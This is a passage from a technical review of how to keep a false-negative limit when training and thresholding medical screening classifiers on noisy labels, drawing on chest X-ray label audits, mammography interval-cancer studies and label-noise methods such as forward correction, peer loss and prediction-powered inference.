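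Labels taken from a radiology report can miss findings that radiologists see on the image and include findings that they don't see there. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, had two consultant radiologists label 650 Cambridge studies twice, once from the image without the report and once from the report without the image. Across 12 conditions, 469 of the 794 findings labelled from the images were negative in the report labels, and 245 of the 618 findings labelled from the reports were negative in the image labels. An earlier audit of 1,000 studies, *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019), found a similar pattern. Automatic labels covered 55.6% of the findings on the images, and reviewers saw no abnormality in 194 studies with abnormal reports.

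When the sources disagree, it isn't obvious which is right. The radiologist who wrote the report knew the patient's history, which can help tell an infection from other causes of a white patch on the lung, while the Cambridge readers saw only the image. A programme therefore has to decide what counts as diseased before it can set a limit on missed cases. That decision can also affect which software looks best. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, one family of models had almost unrelated rankings under the two sets of labels.

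Expert readers also disagree with each other. Fytas and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For labels based on images, kappa ranged from 0.15 for atelectasis to 0.67 for fluid around the lung. Two radiologists re-read 120 images from each of two collections for *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and disagreement was most common for visually subtle conditions. Classifiers are also most likely to fail on these cases.

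An audit with several readers needs a rule for combining their answers. In the Cambridge study, a senior radiologist settled disagreements. Counting a finding as present when either reader reported it reproduced the final labels well, with a kappa of about 0.90 for both atelectasis and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid). Requiring both readers to report it lowered kappa to 0.21 for atelectasis and 0.57 for consolidation. The stricter rule is dangerous for a programme with a false-negative limit because it drops cases that one reader missed.

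Language models now write many of these labels. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues cite recent evidence that these models extract labels from reports more reliably than older software, while Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the models' output added label noise. Better extraction can't recover what the radiologist didn't write down. In the cardiomegaly audit, a model that extracted the findings from every report perfectly would still have missed nearly all of the 1,066 cases, because the radiologists either didn't mention the enlarged heart or wrote that the heart wasn't enlarged. Checking the labels with a second language model doesn't solve this, because it would use the same reports. Auditing such labels requires people to look at the images, or a laboratory test.

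### Waiting for missed cases to surface

Follow-up can check people labelled healthy without retesting them all. In breast screening, it finds interval cancers, which surface between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) used these cancers to compare two ways of reading mammograms in a randomised Swedish trial. In one group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other, software assigned each examination to one radiologist or two and helped them detect cancers.

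The counts below follow from the trial's published rates and the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

| | With software | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of known cancers missed | 19.5% | 26.2% |

Without follow-up, neither group would have appeared to miss any cancers.

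Some missed cancers remain undiscovered after two years of follow-up. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, but about 420 were found in the software group and 355 in the standard group. If the standard group also had about 420, its readers missed about 37% of them, not 26%. Part of the difference may be chance, and some of the extra cancers may have been ones that would never have caused symptoms.

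*Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis in women* (Duijm, van der Veer and colleagues, 2025) covered 901,133 Dutch screening examinations. Radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of women later diagnosed with cancer and found that the original readers had missed 345 cancers diagnosed between screenings and 992 found only at a later screening. Follow-up that ended before the next screening would therefore have found about a quarter of these missed cancers. The tests that follow a suspicious mammogram can also go wrong. Another 264 women were diagnosed more than three months after those tests began, and 119 of them had at first received only more imaging.

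Follow-up can also count too many missed cases, since not every interval cancer was visible at screening. Estimates of how many were visible depend on the definition:

- Duijm and colleagues judged that readers had missed 24% of 1,446 interval cancers.
- Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, classified 13% of 429 as missed, 26% as showing minimal signs and 61% as not visible.
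- *Tumour growth rate and invasive interval cancer characteristics* describes 59% of 476 British interval cancers as visible on the earlier mammogram, but only 5% as suspicious.

Lång and colleagues warn that hindsight affects these judgements too, because reviewers who know that a woman developed cancer tend to classify more cases as missed. They tried to limit this by looking at the screening mammogram before the later diagnostic one. Timing gives another clue, since 17 of the 19 cancers that reviewers considered truly negative at screening in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* surfaced in the second year. Neither way of counting is clearly right, so a programme could calculate its FNR both with all interval cancers and with only those that reviewers judge to have been visible at screening.

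### Setting the threshold on verified cases

With enough verified cases, a developer can keep a false-negative limit without modelling the label noise. The umbrella algorithm needs only held-out diseased cases, so the developer can run it on verified ones and leave the noisy labels out of this step. The score can still come from a model trained on noisy labels, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the score's quality. With a 5% limit and a 5% tolerance, 59 verified cases are enough. The guarantee holds for a finite sample and for any pattern of label errors, provided the verified cases are a random sample of all diseased people in the population the programme will screen.

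The simplest way to collect verified cases breaks this condition. Diseased people are easiest to find among those labelled diseased, so a developer may re-test only this group and discard anyone found to be healthy. The remaining cases are all truly diseased, but they represent only the diseased people whom the labeller found. In the earlier example with obvious and subtle cases, the FNR measured on such a sample is 3.8%, but the true rate is 9.6%.

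This kind of verification can make the programme less safe than no verification. In one version of that example, the labeller also called 90 ordinary healthy people diseased, which raised the measured FNR to 12.2%. A programme with a 5% limit would have lowered its threshold in response. Re-testing removes those 90 people and returns the measured rate to 3.8%, so the programme leaves its threshold unchanged.

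The same trap appears in Norwegian data on two versions of a commercial mammography program. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, applied both versions to 117,709 examinations. The program scores each one from 1 to 10. If it flagged only examinations with a score of 10, it would miss these cancers:

| | Older version | Newer version |
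|---|---|---|
| Cancers that radiologists found at screening | 95 of 737 (12.9%) | 48 of 737 (6.5%) |
| Interval cancers | 110 of 200 (55.0%) | 111 of 200 (55.5%) |
| All cancers | 205 of 937 (21.9%) | 159 of 937 (17.0%) |

A developer who verified only the radiologists' findings would conclude that the update had halved the FNR. The update made no difference to the cancers the radiologists had missed, although some of those were probably not visible at screening.

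### Sampling the cases labelled healthy

The remedy is to verify a random sample of the people labelled healthy as well. Because the developer checks a smaller share of this group, each diseased person found there has to stand for several others. If $p_i$ is the probability that person $i$ was selected for checking, that person gets the weight $w_i=1/p_i$, and the estimated FNR at threshold $t$ is

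$$\widehat{\mathrm{FNR}}(t)=\frac{\text{total weight of verified diseased people with a score below } t}{\text{total weight of all verified diseased people}} .$$

When the disease is rare, it takes many checks to find each diseased person who was labelled healthy. In the community of 10,000 people described earlier, about 0.2% of the 9,722 people labelled healthy had the disease, so 1,000 checks among them will find about two diseased people, each with a weight of 9.7.

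Suppose the developer checks all 278 people labelled diseased and 1,000 of those labelled healthy, finding 80 diseased people in the first group and two in the second. The classifier misses 4 of the 80. If it catches both of the others, the estimated FNR is 4.0%. If it misses one, the estimate is 13.8%, and if it misses both, 23.6%. Whether a programme meets a 5% limit would therefore depend on one or two people. About 11% of such samples of 1,000 would contain no diseased people.

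The weighted estimate approaches the true FNR as the number of verified cases grows, but the umbrella algorithm's finite-sample guarantee doesn't carry over to it. The proof counts how many held-out cases fall below a score, and the count follows a binomial distribution only if every diseased person had the same chance of being included. There are two simple ways to restore the guarantee:

1. **Discard some of the cases that were easy to find.** The developer checked 10.3% of the people labelled healthy, so a random 10.3% of the verified cases from the other group can stay. Every diseased person then had the same chance of inclusion. This leaves about 10 cases in the example, far short of 59.
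2. **Set a threshold for each group.** The developer runs the umbrella algorithm separately on the diseased people whom the labeller found and on those whom the labeller missed, with half the tolerance for each, and uses the lower threshold. If the FNR is at most 5% in both groups, it is at most 5% overall. Each group needs at least 72 verified cases, and at a missed share of 0.2%, finding 72 missed cases takes about 36,000 checks.

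A developer can reduce the number of checks by checking mainly people who are more likely to be diseased, such as those with symptoms or an abnormal blood test. The weights correct for the uneven selection as long as everyone has some chance of being checked. The classifier's own score is a poor guide because the classifier already flags people with high scores, even though they are more likely to be diseased. The missed cases have low scores, so the developer would find few of them, and each would carry a very large weight.

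### Adding a large noisy dataset to a small verified one

Verified cases are expensive, so several methods combine a small verified set with a large noisy one. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, use the verified set to correct the labels on which the classifier trains. Under class-conditional noise, where $a$ and $b$ are again the probabilities that a diseased and a healthy case get the wrong label, the method works as follows:

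1. Estimate $a$ and $b$ by counting wrong labels in the verified set.
2. Train a model on the noisy set to estimate $r(x)$, the probability that a case with features $x$ is labelled diseased.
3. Convert this into a statement about the true class. If $p(x)$ is the true probability of disease, then $r(x)=b+(1-a-b)\,p(x)$, so $p(x)$ is above one half exactly when
$$r(x)>\tfrac12-\tfrac12(a-b).$$
4. Relabel every case for which $r(x)$ is clearly above or below this cut-off. The width of the margin is chosen by testing several values on the verified set.
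5. For the borderline cases that remain, either ask an expert or draw a random label with probability equal to the estimated $p(x)$, and draw it again in each round of training.
6. Train the final classifier on all of these labels.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 26,684 chest X-rays that had both noisy labels and expert labels for signs of pneumonia. The noisy labels were negative for 2,056 of the 6,012 images that the experts called positive, and positive for 1,296 of the other 20,672. Some of this noise was added on purpose. With these error rates, the cut-off in step 3 is about 0.36.

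The researchers used 70% of the images as the noisy set, 10% as the verified set and the rest for testing. The table shows the F1 score and the AUC. The F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of flagged cases that are truly diseased. The AUC is the probability that a diseased case gets a higher score than a healthy one. Only the F1 score depends on the threshold.

| Training labels | F1 | AUC |
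|---|---|---|
| Verified set only | 0.504 | 0.815 |
| Noisy set, uncorrected | 0.373 | 0.863 |
| Corrected, random labels for borderline cases | 0.565 | 0.860 |
| Corrected, expert labels for borderline cases | 0.572 | 0.867 |
| Correct labels for the whole large set | 0.574 | 0.870 |

The correction greatly improved the F1 score but hardly changed the AUC, so most of the benefit seems to come from a better threshold rather than a better ranking of patients. A programme that sets its own threshold on verified cases would therefore have gained little from the correction here.

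The method can also handle noise that depends on the features by estimating $a$ and $b$ as functions of $x$ from the verified set, but this takes many more verified cases. In one of three simulations with such noise, the version without expert labels did slightly worse than ignoring the noise with 1,000 verified cases and better with 2,000.

The method's theory bounds the overall error rate, and only up to unspecified constants, so it gives no finite-sample guarantee on the FNR. To keep a limit, a developer would have to run the umbrella algorithm on the scores of other verified cases. The cases that experts label in step 5 can't be used because they are borderline and the classifier has already trained on them.

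Prediction-powered inference uses the noisy labels to set the threshold instead. It requires a random sample of $n$ people with both true and noisy labels, and a much larger sample of $N$ people from the same population with only noisy labels. For a threshold $t$, let $g_t(y)$ be 0 if the label $y$ is "healthy". If $y$ is "diseased", let it be $1-\alpha$ when the classifier passes the person and $-\alpha$ when it flags the person. With true labels, the population average of $g_t$ is $\pi(\mathrm{FNR}(t)-\alpha)$, where $\pi$ is the share of people who are diseased. The limit therefore holds exactly when this average is zero or less. The method estimates it by

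$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}g_t(\tilde y_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[g_t(y_i)-g_t(\tilde y_i)\bigr],$$

where $y$ is a true label and $\tilde y$ a noisy one. The first term is the average according to the noisy labels, and the second uses the verified people to correct its bias. The estimate is unbiased for any pattern of label errors, including errors that the classifier shares.

To control the risk of exceeding the limit, the developer computes an upper confidence bound on this average for each threshold in a list fixed in advance. The developer starts with the lowest threshold, moves up until a bound exceeds zero, and uses the last threshold whose bound did not. Raising the threshold can never lower the FNR, so the procedure exceeds the limit only if the bound fails at the first threshold whose FNR is over the limit. This gives a finite-sample guarantee on the FNR if the confidence bound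 is valid in finite samples. With the more common bounds based on a normal approximation, the guarantee holds only for large samples.

How much verification this saves depends on the kind of label errors. If the labeller misses 20% of diseased people at random and never calls a healthy person diseased, the method needs only about a fifth as many verified people as an estimate from verified people alone. False "diseased" labels can remove this saving. In the community above, most "diseased" labels are wrong. If a classifier has an FNR and a false-positive rate of 10% each, and its errors are independent of the readers', the correction would have about 18 times the variance of the estimate from verified people alone. The developer can give the noisy labels less weight, but even with the best weight, using them would reduce the number of verified people needed by less than 4%. The method also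 provides no information about the cases that the readers missed unless some of them are in the verified sample, and only about two in every 1,000 people in this community are such cases.

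## Training the classifier's score on noisy labels

The false-negative guarantee comes from setting the threshold on a fair sample of verified cases, so the score only has to rank diseased people above healthy ones as reliably as possible, to keep false alarms down. Most research on learning from noisy labels aims to reduce total errors instead, so its results may not apply directly to a programme with a false-negative limit.

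### Why class-conditional noise leaves the ranking intact

The relabelling method in the previous section relied on a formula linking $p(x)$, the probability that a person with features $x$ is diseased, to $r(x)$, the probability that this person's label is "diseased". The formula follows from the two ways in which that label can arise: the person is diseased and the labeller notices, or the person is healthy and the labeller gets it wrong. Hence

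$$r(x)=(1-a)\,p(x)+b\,(1-p(x))=b+(1-a-b)\,p(x).$$

This is a rising straight line whenever $a+b<1$, so label noise changes the probabilities but keeps their order. For the X-ray readers in the earlier examples ($a=20\%$, $b=2\%$), true probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% become 9.8%, 41% and 72.2%.

Neyman-Pearson classification needs only the order of the scores. The best rule ranks people by the likelihood ratio, and $p(x)$ rises with that ratio, so $r(x)$ gives the same ranking. A model that learned $r(x)$ perfectly from noisy labels would be the ideal score for every limit $\alpha$, and its developer could train it without knowing $a$ or $b$. The matrix is needed only to convert $r(x)$ back into a probability of disease, for instance to report to a patient. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, credit a 2019 paper by Scott with proving this kind of immunity for a criterion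 similar to the Neyman-Pearson one.

Diochnos explains a related result about ranking classifiers rather than people. If every label flips with the same probability $\eta$ below one half, a classifier with true error rate $e$ disagrees with a share $\eta+(1-2\eta)e$ of the noisy labels, so the classifier that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels also makes the fewest real errors. This result requires labels in both classes to flip at the same rate, but the result about ranking people does not.

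Class-conditional noise also lets a developer compare two scores without true labels. The AUC, which measures how well a score ranks people, satisfies

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{AUC}}-\tfrac12=(m_0-m_1)\left(\mathrm{AUC}-\tfrac12\right),$$

where the tilde again marks a value measured on noisy labels. The score with the higher measured AUC therefore has the higher true one. With the readers' labels, a score with a true AUC of 0.90 would appear to have 0.82 in the clinic where 10% of people are diseased, and 0.61 in the community where 1% are. Differences between scores shrink by the same factor, so it takes many more cases to see them in the community.

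### Where the argument fails

If the error rates depend on the features, $a$ and $b$ become $a(x)$ and $b(x)$, and $r(x)$ need not rise with $p(x)$. The labeller in the earlier example of obvious and subtle cases missed 80% of the subtle ones and made no other errors. A patient with a faint shadow and a 60% chance of disease therefore has only a 12% chance of a "diseased" label, while a patient with a conspicuous shadow and a 30% chance of disease has a 30% chance of that label. A model that learns these labels perfectly ranks the two patients in the wrong order. A threshold set on verified cases can still keep the false-negative rate within the limit, but catching the first patient means flagging everyone whose chance of a "diseased" label is 12% or more.

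Feature-dependent noise does not change the ranking if $r(x)$ still rises with $p(x)$. This could be true of a reader who makes more mistakes the closer $p(x)$ is to 1/2. The condition can fail when two hospitals with different readers pool their labels, even if the noise within each hospital is class-conditional, because a network can often identify the hospital from the image.

With three or more classes, class-conditional noise alone can make the ranking wrong. Suppose readers label 90% of TB cases, 30% of pneumonia cases and no healthy people as TB. A patient with a 30% chance of TB who is otherwise healthy gets a TB label with probability 27%. A patient with a 20% chance of TB and a 70% chance of pneumonia gets one with probability 39%. The noise matrix is useful for the score here, because inverting it recovers the correct order. Merging pneumonia and healthy into a single "no TB" class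 doesn't avoid the problem, because the error rate within the merged class would depend on the features.

The argument also assumes that the model learns $r(x)$, which very simple or very flexible models may fail to do. If $p(x)$ follows a logistic curve, $r(x)$ is a flattened version of it, and fitting an ordinary logistic curve to the noisy labels can give the features the wrong relative weights. Yao and colleagues cite older findings that linear discriminant analysis tolerates label noise fairly well, but that the noise can badly degrade quadratic discriminant analysis and nearest-neighbour methods.

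A large neural network can make the opposite mistake and memorise the label of every training case. It typically learns the general pattern first and the individual labelling errors later. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, trained networks to recognise nine tissue types on slides of colorectal cancer. With 20% random label noise, accuracy under ordinary training peaked at 94% and fell to 84% by the end. Memorisation also pushes predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1, so the developer has a less detailed ranking of cases in which to set a threshold.

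### Correcting the loss with the transition matrix

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average loss, which penalizes predictions that disagree with the labels. If the model gives a person probability $\hat p$ of disease, the usual log loss, or cross-entropy, is $\ell_D=-\log\hat p$ for a label of "diseased" and $\ell_H=-\log(1-\hat p)$ for "healthy". Two older corrections, which Patrini and colleagues set out for neural networks in 2017, change this loss using the transition matrix.

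Backward correction replaces the two losses with

$$\ell_D^{\text{back}}=\frac{(1-b)\,\ell_D-a\,\ell_H}{1-a-b},\qquad \ell_H^{\text{back}}=\frac{(1-a)\,\ell_H-b\,\ell_D}{1-a-b}.$$

The corrected loss averages to $\ell_D$ over the labels a diseased person might receive and to $\ell_H$ over those a healthy person might receive, so the average corrected loss on noisy labels is an unbiased estimate of the average loss on true labels. However, the corrected loss includes a subtracted term, so it can have no lower limit. For the X-ray readers, the corrected loss for a "diseased" label is $1.26\,\ell_D-0.26\,\ell_H$. As $\hat p$ approaches 1, $\ell_H$ grows without limit and the corrected loss falls towards minus infinity. A flexible network can therefore keep lowering its training loss by pushing $\hat p$ closer to 1 for the cases labelled diseased.

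Forward correction leaves the loss alone and changes the prediction. It converts $\hat p$ into the probability of a "diseased" label and compares this with the label on record:

$$\ell_D^{\text{fwd}}=-\log\bigl(b+(1-a-b)\hat p\bigr),\qquad \ell_H^{\text{fwd}}=-\log\bigl(1-b-(1-a-b)\hat p\bigr).$$

With unlimited data, the best $\hat p$ under forward correction is the true probability $p(x)$. The method needs no inversion, and its loss never becomes negative. For two classes, the conversion is the increasing linear function above, so in the ideal case forward correction and ordinary training give the same ranking. The correction can still help a simple model, because it lets a logistic curve for $p(x)$ fit the noisy labels properly.

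Forward correction doesn't prevent memorisation, even with the exact matrix. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. Accuracy peaked early and then fell back to that of uncorrected training. They show that a network which fits every label assigns each training case to the true class most likely to have produced its label. With two classes and $a+b<1$, that is always the class on the label, as in uncorrected training.

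In the same paper's comparison on CIFAR-10 with 50% random noise, forward correction reached 79.8% accuracy and ordinary training 79.4%. DivideMix, a method that guesses which labels are wrong and treats those cases as unlabelled, reached 94.6%. Forward correction clearly outperformed ordinary training when Feng and colleagues fitted only a linear classifier on top of a network already trained to represent images. Its most consistent gain in that setting was in calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies.

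T-revision (2019) allows for error in its estimated matrix. It trains the classifier with $\hat T+\Delta T$, where $\hat T$ is the initial estimate and $\Delta T$ is a correction adjusted along with the classifier. On Clothing1M, a large set of clothing photographs with real label errors, Feng and colleagues list accuracies of 71.0% for T-revision, 69.8% for forward correction, 69.0% for ordinary training and 74.8% for DivideMix.

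A small set of examples with verified labels can be used to estimate the matrix instead. In *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation*, Kye, Choi and colleagues (2021) train a network with two output layers, one for noisy labels and one for true labels. They estimate each class's row of the matrix by averaging the noisy-label layer's predictions over the verified examples of that class, then train the true-label layer with forward correction. A screening programme with only a few hundred verified cases would have to choose between using them to estimate the matrix and using them to set the threshold, which would give a guarantee on the false-negative rate.

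### Losses that need no matrix

A loss is symmetric if its values for the two possible labels always add up to the same constant, $\ell_D+\ell_H=C$. If a label is wrong with probability $\eta$, the expected noisy loss is then

$$(1-\eta)\,\ell+\eta\,(C-\ell)=\eta C+(1-2\eta)\,\ell,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss for the true label. For $\eta$ below one half, the same model minimises both. When the two classes have different error rates, the developer can still avoid the matrix by giving the cases labelled diseased and those labelled healthy equal total weight. The sum of the two average losses is then a constant plus $m_0-m_1$ times the same sum for true labels.

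The best-known example is the absolute error, which is $1-\hat p$ for a "diseased" label and $\hat p$ for a "healthy" one. Its expected value, $p(1-\hat p)+(1-p)\hat p$, is a straight line in $\hat p$, so the ideal prediction is 1 for everyone above a cut-off and 0 for everyone below. A flexible model trained to perfection on this loss would therefore split people into two groups at a cut-off the developer didn't choose, and its scores couldn't rank people within either group.

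*Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) reports that symmetric losses are also hard to optimise and that newer asymmetric losses give better results in practice. Many researchers compromise by combining a symmetric loss with some ordinary log loss. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) finds that noise-tolerant losses, including one such mixture, tend to do poorly on real data with a high share of wrong labels.

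Peer loss, which Yang Liu and Hongyi Guo introduced in 2020, works differently. For each case $i$, the developer draws two other cases $j$ and $k$ at random and subtracts the loss for the features of one paired with the label of the other:

$$\ell\bigl(\hat p(x_i),\tilde y_i\bigr)-\ell\bigl(\hat p(x_j),\tilde y_k\bigr).$$

The subtracted term removes any reward for merely matching how common each label is. If the loss simply counts errors, the expected value under class-conditional noise is

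$$-2\,(1-a-b)\,\pi(1-\pi)\,(1-\mathrm{FNR}-\mathrm{FPR}),$$

where $\pi$ is the share of people who are diseased. The noise rates only change the scale, so the developer can minimise peer loss without knowing them. The result is the classifier with the smallest sum of FNR and FPR, which treats a percentage point of one as equal to a percentage point of the other. A programme with a limit on missed cases would still have to replace the threshold.

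### Training that ignores the noise

The simplest option is to train on the noisy labels as if they were right. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues argue that this is close to the best that anyone can do without further information about the noise, even when it depends on the features. Their argument rests on how much a noisy label reveals about the right decision for each person. For two classes, this relative signal strength is

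$$M(x)=\max\left\{\frac{r(x)-\tfrac12}{p(x)-\tfrac12},\,0\right\}.$$

It is zero when the more likely label differs from the more likely true class. For the X-ray readers, it is about 0.56 for a person with a 90% chance of disease, 0.33 at 70%, and zero between 50% and 61.5%.

The paper's main inequality holds for any classifier and any $\kappa>0$. The amount by which the true error rate exceeds the lowest possible one is at most

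$$P\bigl(M(x)\le\kappa\bigr)+\frac1\kappa\times(\text{excess error rate on noisy labels}).$$

More training data reduces the second term if the developer's class of models includes the best classifier for the noisy labels, but it doesn't reduce the first. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, any method trained only on noisy labels has an excess error of at least half the share of people with weak signal. Ignoring the noise is therefore within a factor of two of optimal on the first term.

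The worst case covers every possible pattern of noise, including patterns that nobody could detect from the labels, so a developer who knows more about the noise can do better than the worst case. For example, moving the cut-off from 50% to 41% removes the readers' zero-signal zone between 50% and 61.5%, and setting the threshold on verified cases makes this change automatically.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues also show when the most likely label is always the most likely true class. For this to hold for any data distribution, the noise must be symmetric, with all wrong labels equally likely. If the features fully determine the true class, a much weaker condition is enough, namely that for every case the correct label is more likely than any particular wrong one. With two classes, this condition ranks every diseased person above every healthy one, even if the noise depends on the features.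 A labeller who misses 80% of subtle cases violates it for those patients.

These results assume a classifier that doesn't memorise its training labels, and the paper acknowledges that large networks trained from scratch do. It therefore recommends taking a network that has learned to describe images without these labels and fitting a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, to its output with the noisy labels. With features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, this gave 95.7% accuracy on a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators got 40% of the labels wrong. The best specialised method on the public leaderboard, ProMix, had 96.3%. On CIFAR-100 with human errors, the simple approach reached 83.2%, compared with 73.8% for the best specialised method.

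Much of that advantage may come from DINOv2 rather than from ignoring the noise, since the leaderboard methods did not start from its features. The approach also needs features that suit the task. Feng and colleagues tested a similar design, with a frozen network, a linear classifier and forward correction. On CIFAR-10 with 90% random noise, it kept 82.5% accuracy, while ordinary training fell to 42.7%. On the clothing photographs it reached only 61.9%, well below ordinary training. A developer working with chest X-rays would want features from a network trained on many X-rays, and could compare candidate networks by their AUC on noisy labels if the noise is roughly class-conditional.

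### Giving doubtful labels less weight

Conformal margin risk minimisation, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Margin Risk Minimization*, propose, adds one term to any existing loss and requires no noise rates or verified cases. In each batch of training cases, it works as follows:

1. Compute each case's margin $M_i$, the model's probability for the recorded label minus its highest probability for any other label. A negative margin means that the model disagrees with the label.
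2. Find the cut-off $\tau$ below which a chosen share of the margins fall, typically 10% to 20%.
3. Give each case a weight $w_i$ that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at the cut-off.
4. Add $-\lambda$ times the average of $w_iM_i$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect.

The extra term pushes the model to separate the classes further, mainly on cases whose labels already fit its predictions. In a test on CIFAR-100 with 20% noise, more than 78% of the cases with a weight below one half were mislabelled. The term raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points across three image collections and four base losses. Adding it to the noise-ignoring method above raised that method's accuracy on the badly labelled CIFAR-10 from 95.7% to 97.2%.

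Despite its name, the method gives no conformal guarantee about new cases. Shi and colleagues prove a bound that holds for any pattern of noise, but it includes the average distance between the noisy and true label probabilities, which more data cannot reduce. It also includes the smoothing parameter of the weights, which they set to 1 in their experiments. Margins only range from −1 to 1, so the bound is not very informative about the models they trained.

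The two-class experiments are more relevant to screening. The researchers flipped 20% of the training labels in Adult, a census dataset with two income groups, and tested on correct labels:

| Base loss | AUC, without → with | FNR, without → with | FPR, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.784 → 0.852 | 7.3% → 8.2% | 57.1% → 42.2% |
| Focal loss | 0.809 → 0.872 | 13.6% → 12.8% | 38.8% → 32.4% |
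| Hinge loss | 0.808 → 0.847 | 2.9% → 4.8% | 80.7% → 58.5% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 0.819 → 0.846 | 11.9% → 17.2% | 42.4% → 28.6% |

The ranking improved in all four rows, but the FNR rose in three. Anyone who used these classifiers as trained would miss more positive cases, whereas a developer who reset the threshold could probably turn the better ranking into fewer false alarms. This gain isn't certain because the AUC averages over all thresholds, and a programme with a 5% FNR limit uses only those at one end. The two-class version accepts separate tolerances for the two kinds of error, but it applies them to noisy labels during training, and they don't limit the final FNR.

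Down-weighting is particularly risky in medicine because the model gives a subtle tumour a low score, so it also gets a low margin even when its label is correct. DivideMix and Co-teaching, in which two networks choose training cases for each other, have the same problem because both assume that wrong labels are harder to fit than correct ones (*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, 2026). Experiments with random label flips, such as the Adult experiment, cannot show whether a method discards the hard cases that matter most for training a screening model.

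### Comparisons on medical images

Ma and colleagues compared ordinary training with ten methods for noisy labels. The table shows accuracy on the colorectal slides with 50% label noise, either random or dependent on the image. A trained network generated the image-dependent errors, so most of those wrong labels were plausible. "Selected" means the researchers stopped training at the point with the best accuracy on noisy validation labels, and "final" is the average accuracy over the last rounds of training.

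| Training method | Random, selected | Random, final | Image-dependent, selected | Image-dependent, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 93.0% | 52.3% | 76.3% | 56.5% |
| T-revision | 87.2% | 52.4% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 94.3% | 58.8% | 90.4% | 56.2% |
| Co-teaching | 87.7% | 82.8% | 89.6% | 86.5% |

Symmetric cross-entropy adds a reversed log loss to the ordinary one. When the noise was random, choosing when to stop training mattered more than choosing the method, and noisy validation labels were good enough for deciding when to stop. When the noise depended on the image, ordinary training did much worse, and T-revision, whose matrix assumes class-conditional noise, did even worse.

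These figures measure overall accuracy on nine tissue types, where the ranking argument for two classes doesn't apply. The order of methods may also change with the data; *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* gives this warning about artificial noise in general. Neither this comparison nor that of Feng and colleagues includes peer loss, so it is unclear how well it now compares with other methods.

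### Good accuracy does not keep a limit

Yao and colleagues tested whether accuracy-oriented methods keep a false-negative limit. They drew three normally distributed features for each person, labelled equal numbers of people diseased and healthy, and made 5% of the labels in each group wrong. The limit and the tolerance were both 10%, and they repeated each experiment 1,000 times. They gave backward correction the true noise rates.

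| Cases with each label | T-revision: runs over the limit | T-revision: average FPR | Backward correction: runs over the limit | Backward correction: average FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 71.3% | 16.5% | 99.4% | 15.1% |
| 500 | 67.5% | 15.3% | 97.7% | 13.9% |
| 1,000 | 65.1% | 14.6% | 77.0% | 16.1% |
| 2,000 | 62.1% | 14.7% | 12.7% | 19.9% |

Neither method takes $\alpha$ or $\delta$ as an input, so neither could be set to meet the false-negative limit. Both are designed to find the classifier with the fewest total errors, which in this simulation has an FNR and an FPR of 13.2% each. A method that always found this classifier would therefore have exceeded the 10% limit in every run.

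The false alarms confirm that the methods were using the wrong threshold. The lowest possible FPR at an FNR of 10% is 17.0%, even with complete knowledge of both distributions. T-revision's average FPR was below that at every sample size, which is possible only if its average FNR was above 10%. Backward correction's FNR came close to the tolerance at 2,000 cases per label, but its FPR had risen to 19.9% by then. It was missing fewer cases and raising more false alarms, although nobody had specified that trade-off.

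The same paper also reports results for linear discriminant analysis trained on the noisy labels with no correction, where only the threshold was adjusted for the noise. With 2,000 cases per label, this exceeded the limit in 8.7% of runs and had an average FPR of 20.1%, almost the same as backward correction. The researchers didn't compare false alarms across methods with every threshold set by the same rule, so the results don't show which training method produces the best score.

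## Setting the threshold when bounds on the noise are known

If label errors don't depend on the features, a threshold set on noisy labels causes too many false alarms, because healthy people labeled "diseased" count as missed cases when the classifier calls them healthy. A developer who knows roughly how common these mislabeled people are can subtract them from the missed cases and raise the threshold. Yao and colleagues built this subtraction into the umbrella algorithm, using only noisy labels and two numbers that describe the noise.

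### Estimating how many apparent misses are healthy people

Let $D(t)$ be the measured FNR minus the true FNR at threshold $t$. Under class-conditional noise, $D(t)=(1-m_0)(1-\mathrm{FNR}-\mathrm{FPR})$. The developer can't calculate this directly because it contains the true error rates. However, the same combination of error rates determines how differently the classifier treats the two labelled groups. If $\tilde S_D(t)$ is the share of cases labelled diseased that it flags, and $\tilde S_H(t)$ the share of cases labelled healthy, then

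$$\tilde S_D(t)-\tilde S_H(t)=(m_0-m_1)(1-\mathrm{FNR}-\mathrm{FPR}).$$

Dividing one equation by the other gives

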